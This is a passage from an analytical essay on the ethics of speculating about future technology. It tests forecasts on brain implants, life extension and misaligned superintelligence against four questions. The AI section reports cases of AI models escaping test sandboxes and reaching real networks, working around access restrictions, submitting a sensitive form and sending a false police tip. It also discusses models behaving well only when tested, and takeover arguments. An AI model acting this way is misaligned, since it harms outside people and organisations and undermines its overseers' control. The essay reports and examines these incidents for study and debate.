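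Even inside the horizon, he wants ethicists to identify particular features of a system that would make certain harms or benefits more likely, not to predict how everything will turn out. He applies this to AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks without direct human supervision. A few large technology companies already have considerable power over the people who use their platforms, and that power will probably grow if the same companies also supply the agents that act for people. This doesn't imply that a few companies' agents will end up running the economy, because laws, competition or a different design could counteract this hazard. Similarly, a doctor can tell a patient that high blood pressure increases the risk of a stroke without predicting when or how the patient will die.

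Lazar thinks anticipatory ethics is usually a bad strategy beyond the horizon, and that we would probably do better to gather more evidence before deciding anything. The difficult case is what he calls transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every sector of society and have abilities that are hard to foresee in detail. He suspects it lies within the horizon, although he says this is open to debate. He expects such systems to have a similar architecture to current ones, to come from the same leading companies, and to arrive in a world whose large-scale structures we broadly understand.

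The horizon depends on institutions staying relatively fixed, but transformative AI would by definition change them. We might therefore understand its arrival fairly well and still know very little about society ten years later. Lazar partly allows for this, since he thinks it's more justifiable to trace step by step how AI could change the society we have than to just imagine the end result.

Lazar's standard is more permissive than Nordmann's. Nordmann wants a precedent, while Lazar accepts a capability that nobody has demonstrated yet, as long as it is a plausible extension of something that exists. People can therefore agree on Lazar's rule and still argue about what counts as plausible.

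### Exploring a future and giving advice about it

Grunwald tries to settle the dispute over speculative ethics by separating applied ethics, which deals with practical decisions, from what he calls explorative philosophy. He places all reflection on speculative futures in explorative philosophy, including questions about what a vision of the future means, what it assumes about human beings and what anyone could know about it. He thinks speculation has a legitimate place in reflection on technology, as long as people are clear about how little they know.

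In *Die hermeneutische Erweiterung der Technikfolgenabschätzung* (roughly, "the interpretive extension of technology assessment"), Grunwald (2015) gives a reason for drawing the line there. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's consequences, usually to help people make decisions about it. You can only assess consequences if you have some grounds for anticipating them, so without such grounds, any guidance has to come from something other than weighing consequences.

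A philosopher can use an imagined mind-reading machine to ask why we would mind a stranger knowing our thoughts more than a stranger knowing our bank balance. The answer might be interesting even if nobody ever builds the machine. A lawyer who wants parliament to pass a law about such machines is giving advice, and needs some reason to expect them and some idea of what they would detect. It's easy to slide from asking the philosopher's kind of question to giving the lawyer's kind of advice within a single article.

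Grunwald's "never" sounds too strict, because exploring an unlikely future can reveal something worth doing. Someone thinking about mind-reading machines might realise that employers can already learn too much about their staff from existing devices. But any advice that follows would be based on the existing devices, so you could leave the imaginary machine out of the argument.

### Four questions to ask

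Neither Nordmann nor Lazar sets out a single test for arguments about the future. This reference has assembled one from their work, using Grunwald's distinction to interpret the results. It consists of four questions:

1. Does the "if" survive to the end of the argument?
2. What supports it?
3. Would the proposed action affect it, or affect what follows from it?
4. Can we act usefully now?

The first question comes from Nordmann's complaint about foreshortening. The second comes from his account of the climate debate, where people checked the trend before demanding action. Lazar's horizon helps answer the second question, because a plausible extension of an existing system has more support than an invention unrelated to anything we have.

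The third question combines the other thing people asked about the climate, whether they could stop the trend, with Lazar's condition that we have ways to influence the outcome. The fourth, about timing, draws on Lazar's conditions about speed and on the point that nobody needs to hurry if waiting has no downside.

The questions are for testing individual arguments rather than whole topics, because a good argument and a bad one can be about the same technology. If an argument does badly only on the second question, its subject may still be worth exploring in Grunwald's sense, but the argument isn't yet a basis for advice. An argument with several "ifs", like the one about misaligned superintelligence, needs an answer to the second question for each one.

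Passing the test doesn't make something a priority. The list leaves out Lazar's third condition, about how good or bad the outcomes could be, so an argument about something trivial could pass easily. The questions also don't settle how much support is enough, which will depend partly on how bad the outcome would be and what preventing it would require.

### Trying them on climate change and life extension

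The usual argument for cutting emissions is that if we go on burning fossil fuels, the planet will keep warming, so we should burn less. The argument stays conditional, because cutting emissions is meant to stop the "if" from coming true. Temperature records and the physics of carbon dioxide strongly support the link between burning fossil fuels and warming. Cutting emissions would reduce the warming, and acting now is useful because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so every year of delay adds to the total.

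Suppose someone argues that the Netherlands will soon be under water, so everyone should leave Rotterdam this year. Leaving would protect people from a flood, so this argument does reasonably well on the third question. But it drops the "if", the evidence doesn't support a flood on that timescale, and the Dutch would have time to strengthen their dykes or move later. The science behind the first argument doesn't justify this one.

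Some people propose cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere. No country relies on this today, but Nordmann points out that volcanic eruptions provide a precedent, and that people discuss what the idea would commit us to, since we will have to maintain the particles forever if we ever come to depend on them. This conditional concerns a technology that nobody has deployed, but it bears on a present decision because we can consider the commitment before we start. It identifies a hazard in the way Lazar recommends, without describing the society that would have to live with it.

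Indefinite life extension is a more mixed case. The accusation that doubters are complicit in murder fails the first question. A more careful advocate could say that research might one day let people live indefinitely, so we should fund it. This version keeps the "if", and we could start funding the research now. It also does well on the third question, because funding research is one of the few things that could make the "if" come true.

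The careful version therefore depends mostly on the second question. Nordmann wrote in 2007 that unlimited life extension needed profound breakthroughs that looked "theoretically possible at best". He also noted that better public health, nutrition and wealth had raised life expectancy without changing the human lifespan, so you can't extrapolate from rising life expectancy to immortality. Nordmann is a philosopher who was judging the field as it stood nearly two decades ago, and an advocate could answer him with newer results from biology. But those results would have to support indefinite life, because a drug that gave people five more healthy years could be well worth funding without bringing immortality much closer.

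The fourth question has different answers for different preparations. Pension rules for people aged 150 could wait until a treatment exists, because a patient who is 100 today wouldn't reach that age for another 50 years. Deciding who gets the treatment would be much more urgent, because people would be dying without it from the first day. The case for planning in advance is therefore stronger for access than for pensions, but how far in advance depends on how long the rules would take to write and how much warning the clinical trials would give.

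## What has become of the "if" since 2007

Nordmann's critique depends on someone judging which futures are credible. He made several such judgments himself, and nearly two decades later we can check some of them. The easiest to check is his judgment of a forecast he ridiculed in both 2007 and 2008, because the forecast gave numbers and a date.

### From two bits to 75 words a minute

The forecast comes from the workshop minutes on brain-controlled spelling devices, which let totally immobilised patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. In 2002 the patients could send 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, which Nordmann converts to five letters. According to the minutes, people might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress".

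It isn't clear what a similar rate means here. Five letters make about one word, so the devices managed about one word a minute in 2006. Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so they had to become 160 times faster. They had become 20 times faster in the previous four years. If they had kept multiplying their speed at that rate, it would have been 20^(t/4) words a minute t years after 2006, which reaches 160 late in 2012 and about 36,000 in 2020. If they had instead kept adding 9.5 bits a minute each year, patients would have managed about four words a minute in 2020.

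The 2020 date follows from neither curve. It requires growth of about 44 per cent a year, while the measured growth was more than 110 per cent. Nordmann treats the forecast as Moore's law applied to the brain, but it was much more cautious than the data behind it. Its main weakness is that it relies on only two data points, which almost any curve could fit.

The forecast was wrong. According to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, people with implants before 2020 communicated by steering a cursor or clicking on letters. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that an improved system of this kind averaged about eight words a minute, a twentieth of the speed of natural speech.

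Researchers then changed what they decoded. One paralysed man imagined writing with a pen, and software recognised the letters at 18 words a minute. In 2023 two groups published results on decoding attempted speech. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes work with a woman who could no longer talk intelligibly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. As she attempted a sentence, a neural network estimated every 80 milliseconds which speech sound she was making, and a language model computed the most probable words. The other group's system was faster but had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives its error rate.

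*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. In October 2026 Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced figures for one participant's first week, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026).

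| What the person did | Words a minute | Share of natural speech | Errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelled by concentrating, 2006 | about 1 | under 1% | not given | Nordmann |
| Attempted speech, 2023 | 62 | 39% | 23.8% of words | Willett and colleagues |
| Attempted speech, small vocabulary, 2023 | 78 | 49% | 25% of words | *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* |
| Attempted speech at home, 2026 | 56 | 35% | 8% of sentences rated incorrect | Card and colleagues |
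| Neuralink's speech implant, 2026 | 75 | 47% | 5.8% of words | IT之家 |

Speed has hardly changed since 2023, but accuracy has improved a lot. When Card's participant read sentences aloud from a screen as well as he could, the software got more than 99 per cent of the words right, though at only about 31 words a minute.

So the forecasters were wrong about the date, and the devices are still at about half the speed they expected for 2020. But Nordmann was wrong about what it would take to ease the main obstacle. In *Singular Simplicity*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Nordmann (2008) called the concentration needed to send each bit "the critical limit". He thought that easing it would require far more knowledge of how specific thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain. Researchers eased it without that knowledge by recording from the part of the brain that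 controls the movements of speech, because trying to speak comes naturally to someone who did it for decades. Card's participant could use the system for up to 19 hours at a stretch, although tiredness made it less accurate.

The extrapolators can't take much credit either, because the trend they extended was for a kind of device that people then replaced. A reader who commented on the 2008 essay defended this kind of extrapolation by arguing that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, and that as one levels off it tends to set off growth in others. That often happens, but a forecaster who relies on a replacement nobody has invented yet can't know when it will arrive, and the forecast sounded urgent because of its date.

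### Signals and thoughts

Nordmann raised a deeper objection in a footnote. He pointed out that some promising theories treat the content or meaning of a thought as something social that exists among many minds rather than inside one brain. If these theories are right, getting better at detecting signals doesn't bring you any closer to reading thoughts.

The speech implants mostly fit this view. Willett and colleagues also placed electrodes in Broca's area, a region long associated with producing language, and found almost no information there about what the woman was trying to say. The useful signals came from an area that controls the face and mouth, so a device of this kind reads something much closer to mouth movements than to thoughts.

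*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of motor cortex activity in four people with severe speech impairments. Words said silently in the head produced a weaker version of the pattern for words the person was trying to say aloud. When two participants imagined whole sentences, a real-time decoder with a vocabulary of 125,000 words got between 26 and 54 per cent of the words wrong. That error rate is too high for good conversation but far lower than guessing would produce.

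They also looked for inner speech that participants hadn't been asked to produce. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the software decoded tended to rise as the count went on. One woman memorised a sequence of three arrows, and the researchers could partly decode the sequence while she held it in mind. They couldn't do so when she memorised a line drawing, presumably because she pictured it instead of describing it to herself. When participants thought about a topic, such as a favourite quotation from a film, most of the output was gibberish.

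A decoder that the researchers had trained only on attempted speech also picked up inner speech at better than chance, so a speech device might print something its user meant to keep private. To prevent this, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. They also tried a password, a keyword the user must silently say before the device decodes inner speech. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly judged whether she had said it 98.75 per cent of the time.

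Nordmann's distinction still holds, up to a point. Kunz and colleagues decoded words that people were saying to themselves, and they note that researchers disagree about how much of our thinking happens in language. But the distinction matters less for privacy than he suggested. If you silently rehearse your bank card number, you have good reason to object to a machine printing it, whether or not a string of digits counts as a thought.

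In 2009 Nordmann and Rip used the privacy of readable thoughts as an example of speculative ethics. Sixteen years later a laboratory was testing safeguards for a limited version of that problem. The ethicists who raised it had identified a real subject, but it's less clear that starting early helped. Training a decoder to ignore inner speech requires recordings of inner speech from implants like these, which nobody had in 2006. Kunz and colleagues also say that recent progress in the devices prompted the discussion of mental privacy, which suggests that the discussion would have started anyway.

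The enthusiasts had hoped that implants would also enhance healthy people. Nordmann calculated that, on the same trend, everyone would be communicating faster than before by 2025. The people in these studies had all lost the ability to speak clearly, and a healthy person who used an implant instead of talking would communicate about half as fast. Nordmann wrote in 2007 that implants for enhancing healthy people looked "doomed from the start" on economic as well as technical grounds, and so far he has been right.

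### The visions that have not arrived

Molecular manufacturing still doesn't exist, and nobody has stopped ageing. The longest life on record is still 122 years, and it ended in 1997. Governments have so far lost nothing by failing to prepare for an age of abundance.

This is weaker support for Nordmann than it looks. The sentence he criticised gave molecular manufacturing 20 to 50 years, so counting from 2007, it isn't due until 2027 at the earliest. He also chose his examples because he found them absurd, so they aren't a fair sample for estimating how often far-fetched forecasts come true. But by 2006 somebody had already built a brain implant that worked, however slowly, which was not true of the other two technologies. A working device turned out to be a better guide than the slope of the graph.

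### Nordmann's case against the singularity

AI has changed more than anything else on Nordmann's list. In 2007 he called human-level machine intelligence "something that remains incredible". A year later he attacked the singularity, the idea that technology will accelerate until machines improve themselves far beyond us and people perhaps live on as uploaded minds.

Nordmann begins by denying that technical progress is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent over her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mostly seen the arrival of computers. Enthusiasts like to show a chart of productivity that stays almost flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. He thinks the rise reflects the spread of capitalism, with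 its new markets and finer division of labour, which he distinguishes from technical progress.

He adds that even if technology were accelerating, it would be simple-minded to extrapolate the trend. He again objects to applying Moore's law to everything, and points out that the chip industry itself expected the law to run into physical limits.

He also tries to explain why such claims go unchallenged. Research now crosses so many disciplines that even experts have to take a great deal on trust. A scientist who would be indignant at an extravagant claim in her own field lets one pass in a colleague's, and so "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes".

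This is a good criticism of growth curves, but Nordmann says very little in it about AI. A reader posting as TomC objected in 2009 that accelerating technology is only supporting evidence for a singularity, and that the real question is whether anyone can build a self-improving AI. The objection is fair, because everything Nordmann says about his grandmother could be true without settling whether a machine could do research.

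### What machines could do by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

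The proof doesn't contradict any forecast by Nordmann, who made none about mathematics. It doesn't undermine his comparison with his grandmother either, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't save children's lives. But it's no longer reasonable to call it incredible that a machine might do intellectual work at the highest human level, at least in some fields.

It also bears on his worry about trust. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and is too long for anyone to read in full. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians therefore have to trust the checking software, but not Claude or Alpöge. No comparable software exists for checking claims about where AI is heading.

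On self-improvement, AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

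Extending that trend would repeat the mistake in the workshop minutes. Doubling every three months for another four years would make the models about 65,000 times as efficient again, which should make anyone suspicious. But the models are already good at part of the job, whether or not the trend continues. We can't infer from the comparison how much faster AI would progress as a result, because research also depends on chips, electricity and the time it takes to train a model.

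Several developers now say that they are trying to build superintelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that the company was beginning to aim for superintelligence. Meta calls its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has announced no other goal. An announced goal, like funding, is weak evidence that the goal will be achieved. But Nordmann asked ethicists to examine the programmes actually under way, and superintelligence is now the purpose of some of them.

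None of this amounts to superintelligence, and whether anyone will build it remains an "if". But readers can now look at what existing systems do, whereas Bostrom's readers in 2007 had little more to go on than the thought that nobody could rule it out.

### Unintended actions on real systems

The AI risk argument also depends on the superintelligence being misaligned, and on this point too there is now evidence about existing models. Much of it comes from cybersecurity tests, in which a model practises breaking into simulated networks.

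Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, recounts OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

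In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

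The false instructions could partly explain those cases. That explanation is weaker for a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

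Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, describes cases that the company judged much less severe than the earlier break-ins, with minimal real-world impact. But some of them come from the company's everyday use of Claude. For example, the model worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and that the tip was marked as spam.

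Neither available figure shows how common this is in ordinary use. It happened in nine of the 43 government test runs, about a fifth, but the testers had asked the model to hack and had switched off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for its September assessment and found nothing else as bad as the four break-ins, but only about 2 per cent of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look.

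### From these cases to superintelligence

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. So the models seem to have been pursuing an assigned task by unauthorised means. This is misalignment in a fairly weak sense, since the records contain no sign that the models wanted power, or anything else, for its own sake.

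We can see what a model did, but we have to infer what it was aiming at, much as we have to infer thoughts from signals. The same action could come from a settled aim, a misreading of the situation or a habit picked up in training, and only a settled aim would obviously carry over to a different task.

To get from these cases to a conclusion about superintelligence, you would need to show that:

- the fault would persist in much more capable systems, in spite of developers' efforts to remove it;
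- it would lead those systems to work against human control, instead of just overstepping in one task after another;
- people would fail to notice or stop them in time.

The 2026 cases give a little evidence on both sides of the last point. People did find the break-ins, and the damage was limited. But Anthropic missed the January case in its first search and took about seven months to find it.

Some researchers doubt that evidence of this kind can support the larger conclusion. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into their animals and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing for, and that research on scheming risks the same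 mistakes. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, so they presumably take AI risk seriously.

Their criticism applies only partly to the 2026 cases. Establishing that a model entered a company's network without permission doesn't require interpreting its inner life, but the criticism applies fully to the claim that the model did so because it wanted to escape.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, dispute the step for a different reason. They argue that organisations are unlikely to hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable in less important ones, and they regard deceptive behaviour in tests as an engineering problem. If they are right, incidents like the ones in July are roughly the kind of failure that tests are meant to reveal.

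The July incidents count somewhat against that optimism, because a test isn't supposed to harm outsiders. Anthropic says it had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model, so it knew about them and hadn't removed them. That is some evidence that the faults are hard to remove, but it covers only a short period. A better test would be to run successive models through the same exercise, with the same safeguards switched off, and see whether the number falls or rises from nine runs in 43.

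## Arguments about misaligned superintelligence, examined one by one

People who warn about superintelligence give different arguments. Philosophers have argued from what "intelligence" means, one researcher multiplied six probabilities, and a group of forecasters wrote a story with dates. AI companies have written rules that take effect only when a model reaches a certain level of ability. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence for some of these arguments but hardly matter to others, so Nordmann's objection may also apply to some more than others.

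### Intelligence and goals

The shortest argument has two premises. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it (the singularity claim).
2. Intelligence of any level can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligence is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

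The usual illustration is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and turns everything into paperclips, including us.

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the kind people have, at a much higher level. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. The argument would then fail for the same reason as the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so there are no dark feathers.

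They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand might one day question that goal, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of questioning its own.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the problem lies in the singularity claim. Chess programs already play far better than any human, and they are harmless because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to work out that it needs electricity, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to reason about such things outside the game should also be able to ask whether winning matters.

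Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but argues that it could judge another goal only by its present one. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would switch to preserving ecosystems only if switching would produce more paperclips, which it almost never would. He allows for odd exceptions. For example, the machine would switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and offered a mountain of paperclips in return.

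I think most readers would find this a good answer to the charge of ambiguity, because bribing an opponent and pondering a new goal can both serve the same end. But Häggström doesn't settle whether there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and feel bound by them, or it might discover them and not care, as a con artist understands why you would mind losing your savings and takes them anyway.

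Häggström also makes the goal stable partly by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer keeps the thought experiment consistent, but it doesn't show whether the systems companies actually train will have fixed goals of this sort.

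When we apply the four questions to this argument, we find that it keeps the "if", because its conclusion is only that there is a risk. The support for that conclusion is weak, though. The orthogonality thesis is that any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, which is a good reply to someone who assumes that a clever machine must be kind, but gives no reason to expect a bad combination. Nobody proposes an action, so the questions about action have no answer yet.

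Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, set out a longer version of the argument. They add that almost any intelligent system would probably pursue certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that conflict with human interests. They openly conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. They say a defender of the argument should show that obstacles to a machine improving itself indefinitely probably won't arise or, failing that, that the machine has a "non-zero chance" of avoiding them. Nordmann would probably have counted that phrase among his examples of if-and-then reasoning. A non-zero chance is enough for their conclusion, but a government deciding what to do this year needs to know more than that.

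### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tried to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The AI systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He gave each premise in his argument a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

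| Premise: by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
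| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he called the probability that AI destroys humanity's future "double-digit".

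These figures are one careful person's estimates from 2021, 2022 and 2025, and the 5 per cent is no longer current. Scientific research is one of the tasks he had in mind, and AI models are already good at parts of it, so 65 per cent now looks low for the first premise. But raising the first two premises to 100 per cent and leaving the rest unchanged gives a product of only 9.9 per cent. His later estimate was above 10 per cent, so he must also have become more worried about a later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

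Carlsmith had many doubts himself. His probability estimate ranged from about 1 per cent with optimistic inputs to 40 per cent with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The whole picture also struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of that type are usually wrong.

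He knew that splitting an argument into many steps can lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. So he tried a version with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Multiplied together, these give 4.6 per cent. This is reassuringly close to his first answer of 5 per cent, but he admits that he had grown used to that answer by then.

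It's hard to treat the "ifs" in an argument like this as settled without noticing, because anyone who drops one has to change a probability. There is much more evidence today about what AI systems can do than about whether they would seek power. Nothing so far has come close to the scale of damage in the fourth premise, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He expected smaller failures to come first and saw this as a reason for hope, since people might respond to the warnings.

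Those warnings may be hard to get from tests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reformulates his premises and separately states that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well only while being tested, so a good test result would be weaker evidence about the third premise.

Carlsmith's 2021 report forecasts the risk, and he says explicitly that what we should do about it is a further question. Someone who cites the 5 per cent as a reason to fund a particular project therefore still has to show that the project would help.

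### Keeping the "if" from coming true

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do give advice. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow modern AI systems through training, and don't choose or fully understand what the systems end up wanting.
2. A superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would therefore want things its makers never intended.
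3. It could get more of those things in a world without people.
4. It would win any conflict with us, and we would have no second try.
5. So if anyone builds it with such methods, everyone dies.
6. So nobody should build it, and governments should stop everyone from trying.

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an if-and-then sentence about a technology that doesn't exist, with an extreme "then". The book calls for an international ban to keep the "if" from coming true, rather than for preparations for life under a superintelligence.

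Someone might argue that if a superintelligence arrives, it will run the economy, so we should start drafting laws for that economy now. This treats the superintelligence as coming, since the laws are useful only if it arrives, and writing them well would require knowing a great deal about the society it creates. The book instead calls for a ban, which would work by preventing the superintelligence from arriving. To support a ban, people need to know only enough about the result to want to avoid it, and they have to believe that it can still be avoided. Nordmann's complaint about treating the future as unstoppable therefore doesn't apply to the book.

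The same distinction applies further along the basic AI risk argument, which has three "ifs". A ban addresses the "if" about building a superintelligence. Research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the ends people intend, addresses the "if" about misalignment, and work on monitoring and shutting down AI systems addresses the "if" about failing to stop them. All three are forms of prevention, but only the ban would keep superintelligence from being built. In Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, restraint is one of several "security factors" for developing advanced AI safely, alongside progress on safety itself.

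Some critics of AI risk arguments also want prevention, without noticing how much this concedes. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that the simple way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one." He meant this as a reason not to worry, but Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the same thing. Unlike him, they think somebody will build one unless governments step in, and several companies now say they are trying to.

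Other critics think people could stop a superintelligence after it was built. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a computer trying to wipe them out and would turn it off. Others have pointed out that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues think the opportunities to intervene are much better before a superintelligence exists, because afterwards it could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and impersonate anyone.

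A ban on superintelligence would have drawbacks even if superintelligence is impossible. Inspectors can't look for superintelligence directly, so a treaty would have to restrict things that exist, such as large collections of advanced chips, which people also use for other purposes. It would also have to work in every country able to build such a system. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* accepts that this is difficult but argues that people apply a double standard. It says they respond to enormous technical problems in alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, even though slowing AI down isn't obviously much harder.

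The book's weak point is its certainty about the "then". The book is right that you can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go, and a strong chess program will beat you, though you can't guess its moves. The chess example is good support for the fourth premise, that we would lose, but not for the premises about what goals the machine would have, because a programmer gave the chess program the goal of winning. We are sure that ice cubes melt because we have seen it happen many times, and we have no such experience with superintelligence.

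Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on evolution to support those premises. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but people invented contraception. This shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. But it's a single case, and Carlsmith points out that our ancestors' relatives did nothing to steer human evolution, while developers control much of how they train an AI system. They can test it, change the training and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this practice won't help once a system is strong enough to overpower humanity, because developers couldn't recover from their first serious mistake. That is a reason to fear such a mistake, but it doesn't show that developers are certain to make one.

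Carlsmith's figures show how much of the disagreement lies here. If we grant his first two premises, his remaining numbers give a 9.9 per cent chance of catastrophe, while the book's title implies something close to 100. The comparison isn't exact, since the systems he considers could fall well short of superintelligence. But the two sides now recommend similar things. In his 2025 post, Carlsmith says that no benefit of advanced AI currently justifies the risk of developing superintelligence, and he supports the right kind of global prohibition until people understand much better how to develop it safely.

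So the case for a ban doesn't need certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares need certainty more to justify having governments enforce the treaty by military force if necessary. If the ban worked, nobody would ever find out whether they had been right, so it is more important to get the argument for the "then" right in advance.

A public statement from October 2025, which Carlsmith discusses in the comments below his post, makes a smaller claim. It calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. You can agree with it without thinking that everyone would die, because it would only require developers to make their case first.

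### A story with dates in it

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive, but the scenario *AI 2027* gives dates. The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because they didn't think anyone had worked through such a future from beginning to end. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario reached millions of readers, including US vice president JD Vance.

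It's a narrative, but you can extract an argument from it:

1. AI systems take over coding at the leading company in 2027, and then AI research.
2. Automated research produces superintelligence soon afterwards.
3. The company and the US government see signs of misalignment, but they are racing China.
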